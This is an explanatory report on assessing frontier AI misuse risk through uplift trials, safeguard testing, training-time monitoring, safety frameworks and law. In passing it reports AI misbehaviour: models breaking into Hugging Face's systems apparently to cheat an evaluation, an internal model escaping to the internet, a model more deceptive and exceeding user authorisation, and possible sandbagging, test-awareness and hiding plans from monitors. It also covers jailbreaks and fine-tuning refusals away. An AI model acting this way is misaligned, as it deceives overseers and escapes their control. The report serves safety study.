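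Vague thresholds are another obstacle, because a developer cannot calculate how much margin a test score leaves until it has decided what score would be too high. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them.

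## How users, access and safeguards change the risk

To decide which test score would be too high, a developer has to work out what the model would let people do that they couldn't do already, which depends on who those people are. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate that the ladder has to reach. A state laboratory starts with many of the rungs, such as equipment, materials and trained staff, while a novice has very few. A model can add advice, code and troubleshooting, but not physical materials such as enriched uranium. The same model may therefore give a well-equipped group all it still needs to cause harm, while a novice remains far from being able to.

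### Bottleneck assessments and threat simulations

A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can overcome one of the obstacles that specialists think stop most attackers. If the model can't, and the specialists are right about the obstacle, the developer can argue that the risk would stay low even if everyone had the model. The Frontier Model Forum says the assessment usually takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

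The hardest part is deciding how good a result has to be before the obstacle no longer counts. Developers often compare a novice using the model with a human expert, and conclude that the obstacle remains if the novice does far worse at a key task. This assumes that people well below expert level pose no serious danger. That assumption is less safe when many people might try and only one has to succeed.

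A threat simulation reproduces a long stretch of an attack, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts. To study misuse, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't. To study autonomous cyberattacks, they check whether the model can find and exploit new flaws in a test network on its own. A simulation doesn't depend on choosing the right bottleneck, and its results can show what score on a cheaper test should cause concern.

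Simulations are expensive, so the Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically to assess the general state of the technology, and apply the results to similar models. Simulations also leave out some of the difficulty of a real attack, because the organisers provide a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, and tell the participants exactly what to aim for.

### The 2026 biology trial

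*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that stood in for a dangerous one. Of the participants, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received protocols or technical training.

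Four people in the model group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to judge with any confidence which group had the advantage, and two more in the model group would have put it ahead. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

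The team expected far more people to succeed and planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the model group, 68.8% of people completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished the task about six days earlier. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group succeeded. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis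 after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The null result is good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

### Why high test scores did not become uplift

The team had chosen these models partly because they scored well on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On computer-based tasks, similar models helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. In a study that the CSIS guide describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a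 virus. For example, if 10% could do this without a model, about 34% could with one, though carrying out a protocol is much harder than writing it.

Part of the explanation is how people used the models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often did better alone than with a novice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61% and expert virologists averaged 22%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Video may teach people to handle cells better than written advice does.

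The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before assembling them. Choosing the pieces requires no manual skill, so a model should be able to help with it.

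The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. However, many had requested several materials at once, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), instead of 12 out of 56 (21%). But the 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so others given the right advice might have done worse.

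Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' hands-on skills have not improved. This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about later models.

### From uplift to annual risk

Estimating how many attacks to expect takes more than a precise measure of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining that measure with the number of people who might act, how likely they are to want to cause harm, and their chances of succeeding under real conditions.

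Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for lone attackers and very small groups who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parts:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without anyone stopping them
- the share who would try in a given year
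- the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

The first five give the annual probability of an epidemic, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths.

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it could also help plan an attack. In his estimate, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, largely because most of the newly capable people belong to groups he thinks are less likely than biology PhDs to attempt an attack. His 90% range for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

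Estimates like these rely heavily on judgment, and the biology trial gave a rare chance to check some of it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40%. After the respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

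Parry and colleagues also asked what the respondents would think if a later trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The median estimate of outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, a much smaller increase than the fivefold difference in success rates. This is reasonable, because better laboratory skills don't remove the other obstacles to an attack or make people more willing to attempt one. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a separate survey of 46 experts, reported a median estimate of 0.3% annual risk, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The higher forecast may put too much weight on test scores, since novices in the actual trial gained so little from high-scoring models.

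### Testing before and after safeguards

Righetti's higher estimate assumes that nobody adds further protections. Evaluators have to test the model with and without protections to find out what effect they have. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report both results, because either can mislead by itself. The four combinations of results they describe are below.

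| | The finished model reliably refuses | The finished model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe as a service or with open weights | Perhaps safe to release, but safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous ability found | Perhaps safe as a restricted service, unsafe with open weights | Unsafe to deploy until safeguards improve |

If a developer tests only the finished model, refusals may hide dangerous knowledge that comes out when someone steals the weights or uses a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals. Testing just the helpful-only version shows roughly what could happen without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work.

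Some companies let customers tune a model through an online service without seeing its weights, and this tuning can remove the model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues point out that Google reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, while customers could tune two versions of it without restrictions on the training data. The reported tests were therefore weak evidence of what those customers could get from the model.

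In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) compared four models that are now old. They measured chemistry knowledge with questions from WMDP, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have put the two models in the same category. The researchers didn't have versions of the models without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking questions instead, and they chose their danger thresholds only for illustration.

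Developers may teach a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same training run. If so, they have no earlier checkpoint for the test before safeguards and must make a helpful-only version for it.

Neither test gives a firm upper limit, because people may invent new elicitation techniques and jailbreaks after release.

### Internal use

When only a developer's staff use a model, few people can misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum considers misuse by people with few resources a serious concern mainly after wide release. During early testing, developers can also limit access to trusted partners and restrict how much each user can do.

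But internal use has risks that don't depend on the number of users. Employees may work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and anyone who steals those weights gets the model's full abilities. A model that acts on its own can cause harm without any outside users. It may also speed up research on the next model, which would leave less time to prepare safeguards.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of that last effect. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them up to eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result is preliminary and comes from a single task. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so the total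 uplift could be larger.

### A guarded service

A company that offers a model online can check users' identities, train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as people discover them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the effect of these safeguards. Its hypothetical attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

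In one model of misuse risk, safeguards slow an attack down. Specialists estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time, with and without the assistant, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. A red team then tries to defeat the safeguards and measures how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. Suppose an attacker wants ten answers a day, but getting around the safeguards adds two days for every ten answers. Thirty days of work then gives the same chance of success as ten days with an unguarded model. Attackers who would have succeeded on day 20 now need 60 days, and many will have given up by then.

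*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses a simpler calculation to show how the effect of partial blocking can compound over many steps. The task again has 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, so an attacker with a helpful-only model would complete it about 8% of the time. With safeguards, the attacker gets full help on 60% of the steps and poorer help on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. The average chance of success per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls to about two in a million.

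This calculation is persuasive only if the attacker has one try at each step and the successes are independent. A universal jailbreak, which works on any request, would restore full help at every step at once. Attackers who can retry a failed step would also do much better than calculated.

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, and would give the developer a month to respond if the estimated risk is about to become too high. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because each attack takes a long time. Responding within a month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few requests.

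Safeguards may block little misuse in practice. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. They were answering test questions, so their experience doesn't measure how well the safeguards would stop an actual attacker. But it is still a good reason to measure the share of harmful use that a service blocks instead of assuming it is high.

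### Open weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

Assessors should usually assume that a determined misuser faces no working safeguards. Apart from any filtering of the pre-training data, protection has to come from outside the model, for instance from companies that check orders for synthetic DNA.

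### One assessment from start to finish

The invented example below combines these factors for one kind of attack by novices. The numbers are for easy arithmetic and aren't estimates of any real threat.

1. *Base measurement.* The new base model scores 45% on questions about the work involved in the attack. The previous base model scored 30% with the same prompts and settings. The developer decides that the jump calls for a full assessment.
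2. *Gain from techniques.* A helpful-only version with a search tool scores 62%, above the 55% that specialists average. The developer can no longer argue that a lack of expert advice would stop a novice.
3. *Threat model.* Specialists estimate that novices will make 1,000 attempts a year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. After a threat simulation with the helpful-only version, they put the chance with the model at 0.3%.
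4. *Access.* The developer is choosing between a guarded service and open weights.
5. *Safeguards.* Red-team tests suggest that the service would deny useful help to 95% of attempts. With open weights, the developer assumes that nothing blocks them.
6. *Remaining uncertainty.* Specialists think that better prompting and tools could raise the chance of success with the model to 0.6%.

The calculation needs four quantities:

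- N is the number of attempts a year, here 1,000.
- p0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without this model, here 0.001.
- p1 is the chance that it succeeds with the model's help, here 0.003.
- b is the share of attempts that safeguards block from getting that help.

Without the model, the expected number of successes is N × p0, or 1 a year. With the model, the blocked attempts still succeed with probability p0 and the others succeed with probability p1, which gives N × (b × p0 + (1 − b) × p1). Subtracting the first number from the second leaves the successes that the model adds:

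added successes a year = N(1 − b)(p1 − p0)

For the guarded service, the expected number of extra successes is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. The table shows the other cases.

| Form of access | Share blocked (b) | Chance with help (p1) | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded service | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Guarded service, better techniques | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.25 |
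| Open weights | 0 | 0.003 | 2 |
| Open weights, better techniques | 0 | 0.006 | 5 |

Suppose the developer will accept no more than 0.5 added successes a year. The guarded service stays within that limit even with better techniques, while open weights exceed it from the start. The developer can also work backwards from the limit to calculate what share of attempts the safeguards must block. If p1 is 0.006, that share is at least 90%.

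The base measurement is useful in the first step, but it can't supply p1. If the developer had run the simulation with the raw base model, novices might have found it so hard to use that p1 was hardly above p0. The formula would then have given nearly zero for both forms of access.

A failure of security or safeguards can matter more than ordinary use of the service. If a universal jailbreak removed all blocking for one month, and attempts during that month got the model's full help, the expected number for the year would rise from 0.1 to about 0.26. If the weights had a 5% chance of becoming public at the start of the year, the expected number would be 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2, and about half of that would come from the possible leak.

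### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that blocked users have a chance of success of p0, as if they had never had the model. But some may get a few useful answers before the company bans their accounts, which raises their chance above p0, and others may waste weeks on refused requests, which lowers it.

The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If open weights encouraged another 500 people to try, there would be 1,500 × 0.003, or 4.5 successes, compared with 1 without the model, so the model would have added 3.5 successes instead of 2. Using 1,500 as N in the formula would give only 3, because that assumes the 500 newcomers would have tried anyway.

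The estimate also assumes that safeguards block skilled and unskilled attackers equally often. If the 50 attempts that get through came from unusually capable people, and the model raised their chance of success from 0.002 to 0.01, it would add 50 × 0.008, or 0.4, successes a year. This is four times the original estimate. A better assessment would calculate the added successes for each group separately, as Righetti did, and sum them.

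The result also depends on p0. This baseline should include the help people can already get from other models, so it will rise as those models improve. The formula counts every success equally, so to compare attacks that differ in severity, an assessor has to multiply each attack's result by its expected damage.

Nothing blocked the model group in the laboratory trial, so its result is most naturally used as the ratio of p1 to p0. The invented case uses a ratio of 3, which is above the trial's upper limit of 2.62 for mid-2025 models. With open weights, the upper limit would give 1.62 added successes a year, and the pooled estimate of 1.42 would give 0.42. The lower limit of 0.24 would give −0.76, meaning the model made attackers less successful. These figures all assume that help with laboratory tasks translates directly into success at an attack.

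### Harm caused by the model's own actions

The formula doesn't suit harm that a model causes by itself. It starts with people who already want to do something harmful and would have some chance of succeeding without the model. If an agent breaks into a computer system while trying to complete an ordinary task, there may be no such person, so neither N nor p0 has a clear meaning. The CSIS guide gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, apparently to cheat on the test.

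User bans and refusals don't help much when a model exceeds its instructions, because the original request may be harmless. This risk depends on how often the model does this, what its tools and permissions allow, and whether anyone notices in time to stop it.

Assessors who count a model's tasks and estimate the chance of serious harm in each need to account for how those tasks are related. Many copies of an agent run on the same weights, so they may fail in the same way, and they may communicate with one another. A million tasks without incident would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than a million independent trials, especially if the next task gives the agent access to a system it has never used before.

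## Can testing wait until training is finished?

A developer that tests only the finished model avoids most of the problems with base-model scores. The finished model already follows instructions and uses tools, so evaluators can measure what post-training added instead of forecasting it. They also don't have to redo early tests whose results have gone out of date. A model that knows little virology in the second week of training might know much more by the sixth.

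Early checkpoints are hard to test well because evaluators would have to tune each one to rule out failures caused by the format. The Frontier Model Forum sees benefits in earlier assessment but says testing models during training poses technical problems that need more research.

Thorough tests are also slow. A mostly automated comparison with an older model can finish within days, but a bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings need follow-up. The main pre-training run for the larger Olmo 3 model took just over six weeks, only slightly longer than three two-week assessments in a row would take.

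A developer loses little by waiting to test for misuse by people with few resources, because these people can't use the model until its release. If the developer can quickly change or withdraw a service, it can even gather some of its evidence during a limited release. The Forum cautions that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually, not with sudden, severe harm.

### Harm before release

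Waiting is riskier when a model could cause harm before the company gives outsiders access to it. For example, a well-resourced attacker might steal the weights during training and do the post-training themselves. Testing the base model is useful because it measures the capabilities the thief would start with. But a low score doesn't justify weak security, since the thief's own tuning could make the model much more capable.

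According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires suitable security controls for a model that reaches "High" capability while it is still in development. OpenAI can follow this rule in time only if it tests the model, or at least estimates its abilities, before training ends.

Developers also use new models internally before they release them. Anthropic recently limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. One concern is that a model with undetected flaws could help build its successor. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Two weeks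 is enough for many bottleneck assessments but not for a study as long as the eight-week biology trial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before such use, which would be long enough for an eight-week trial if the organisers had already recruited the participants.

The best argument against waiting is that a model can cause harm during reinforcement learning, while it is still being trained. In pre-training a model only predicts text, but in reinforcement learning it runs programs and uses tools. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that an unreleased internal OpenAI research model exploited a misconfiguration in September 2026 and briefly gained limited access to the internet.

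Early testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, so a developer has to secure the test environment before testing an agent's cyber skills. The Forum also warns that a model with deceptive abilities could undermine the assessment. If these abilities develop during training, testing an earlier checkpoint may give more trustworthy results than testing the finished model.

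### Leading indicators

A developer can take quick measurements throughout training and save the more demanding tests for a model that departs from the usual pattern, rather than run a full assessment every week or wait until the end. The Forum calls these measurements leading indicators, and they include loss on technical text and scores on benchmarks that the new model is unlikely to max out. Some developers have begun building dashboards that show them in real time. Others are trying tests with partial credit, which can detect progress on a hard task before the model completes it.

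OpenAI has published one such indicator for 13 of its base models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that the company tracks log-perplexity, another name for validation loss. OpenAI calculated the published figures on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

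In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are few models and they estimated the date of the change from the same data. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

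A change like this can leave a developer much less time to prepare. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years, but at the recent rate it would take less than five months. These estimates assume that the line stays straight, and they don't show which abilities would appear. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that recent models' strong cyber and mathematical abilities would emerge at the losses where they did.

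Suppose a developer predicts from earlier runs that a new model's loss will be 0.80 halfway through training, with a typical error of 0.01, but the actual loss is 0.76. The gap is four times the typical error, too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. The developer could copy the checkpoint, tune the copy to follow instructions, and test it for dangerous skills while the main run continues under tighter security.

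The Forum recommends a similar response to a sharp jump in an area relevant to risk. The developer should investigate immediately and test more thoroughly. If those tests confirm the concern, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the run, restrict access to the model, or add technical protections before any internal deployment. An unexpectedly low result may also need investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

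Leading indicators work best when development goes in small steps. A developer that suddenly makes a model much larger, or uses a new architecture, has less reason to trust the pattern from earlier runs. The Forum suggests identifying such runs before they start and working out what the new model might make possible. The developer might then change the training data, which is harder to do once training is under way.

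### From compute multiples to capability levels

The first safety frameworks often tied testing to effective compute, training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post from the time, OpenAI would first tune the model for dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

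| Developer | Early trigger for testing | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every twofold increase in effective compute (2023) | "High" and "Critical" capability levels, with different duties |
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, or every three months (2023) | Periodic risk reports (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Alert thresholds below its danger levels |

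If effective compute grew a hundredfold, these rules would trigger six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, not counting tests triggered by the passage of time. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's shorter interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It argued that a threefold increase or less could change the risk.

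A compute multiple is easy to check, but it can miss improvements from post-training that take little computation. Under Anthropic's 2024 revision, six months of accumulated progress in tuning and elicitation was therefore also a reason for a new assessment. Current frameworks rely more on what a model can do, which is closer to the actual risk. But assessments are then harder to schedule in advance, because the developer needs a test to know when a fuller one is due.

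Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds low enough that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the company's rule that when a model reaches a threshold, corporate governance bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan. The company's 2025 framework also extended some safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment.

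OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The policy therefore lets OpenAI wait until just before deployment to finish its safeguards for most risks, but not for the most dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

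Of the 12 policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine addressed when or how often to test and eight gave conditions for halting development. Companies can change these commitments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic previously committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

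### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause that followed as OpenAI's first in any part of AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. It did not announce a pause in pre-training. This fits the difference in risk between the two stages, since the immediate danger came from models that could run code and use tools.

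OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones. The smaller runs let it observe how the models behaved, check whether the safeguards worked and collect evidence of alignment with less at stake. Starting with smaller runs is sensible, but they can't show that a much larger one will be safe. Even in the chess experiments, where researchers could check every move, forecasts were least accurate for the largest models.

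OpenAI's new monitoring runs throughout training instead of at a few checkpoints. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. These teams are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

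These measures did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October after adding safeguards and cutting the training systems off from the internet. Singh also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. If OpenAI is right that different training can fix these problems, no test of the base model could have settled whether the product was fit for release.

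### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI now wants to apply the idea while a model is still in training.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

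A Chinese-language article, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, describes the proposed process. The documentation covers how training encourages the intended behaviour and how the developer contains the model and monitors the run. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The developer also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs if it discovers something that invalidates the case, such as a new security flaw.

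The dissenting report and the individual vetoes should make it harder for one enthusiastic team to push a run through. But all the reviewers with a veto work for the company, so they may share its commercial interests. Outsiders would also need enough access to judge whether the evidence supports the argument.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment.

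### A gate for base models

None of these frameworks appears to include a published rule that a base model must pass certain tests before post-training can start. The September proposal applies to reinforcement learning, so its first review could come after the base model is complete. Base-model results could be evidence in a safety case, but OpenAI's guidelines don't set a score that would stop the work.

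Pachocki's proposal comes closest. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor models better. Before crossing a limit, for example, they might have to develop a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a broader proposal for shared safety standards.

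A limit based on loss has an advantage over one based on compute, because loss also reflects better algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one measure of progress and quotes a METR commenter who thinks it is much better than compute alone. But developers use different data and test text, so they would first have to find a fair way to compare their models.

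A more serious problem is that loss doesn't reflect most of what post-training adds. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss. On Cotra and Denain's fitted line, loss fell by only about 0.06 between GPT-4's release and early 2026, while reasoning models greatly improved results in mathematics and coding. A developer could also avoid triggering a gate based on loss by shifting more effort to post-training. Such a gate would therefore need a second one later in development.

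Anthropic has instead delayed the start of pre-training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Delaying protects the base model from the first day of training, but Anthropic must decide when to start based on its own readiness because there is no new model to test yet.

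### What the law requires

European Union law applies earliest in a model's development. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer later does to it, including post-training and updates after release. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer should estimate this total, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, before the pre-training run begins.

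The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the law. Signatories do a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter tests at trigger points during its life. They can define these points by time, computation or stage of development. They also have to define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Measuring the base model would fit well as one of the lighter tests, but the Code doesn't require a test at the end of pre-training.

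California's SB 53 doesn't specify when in training large developers must first test a model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past that threshold. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use.

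New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it counts later training in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The base model is below California's threshold, but reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the first day of training. In the EU, the model would have passed the threshold early in pre-training. If a different company did the reinforcement learning, that company would generally not count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines, because it used 22% of the original computation, which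 is less than the guidelines' threshold of a third.

These laws leave developers a good deal of choice about when to assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. Amodei proposes stricter legislation that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training a frontier model or deploy it internally, and would let regulators block either step.

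### When test results steer training

Early testing is most useful if the developer acts on the results, but acting on them can make later results less trustworthy. Suppose a model fails a test for deception, and the developer trains it on similar cases until it passes. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. The developer can't tell which by running the same test again.

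The same thing can happen without any training on the test. Suppose 20 checkpoints would all score 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge with unlimited questions. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 46% on average. A developer that picked this checkpoint as the safest would seem to have lowered the score by four points, but the difference would be due to chance.

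Monitoring has a similar weakness. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is easy to catch. If training penalises the written plan, the model may stop cheating or only stop writing about it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are in training or under evaluation, which would make a good result harder to interpret. The September guidelines call for developers to track whether a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

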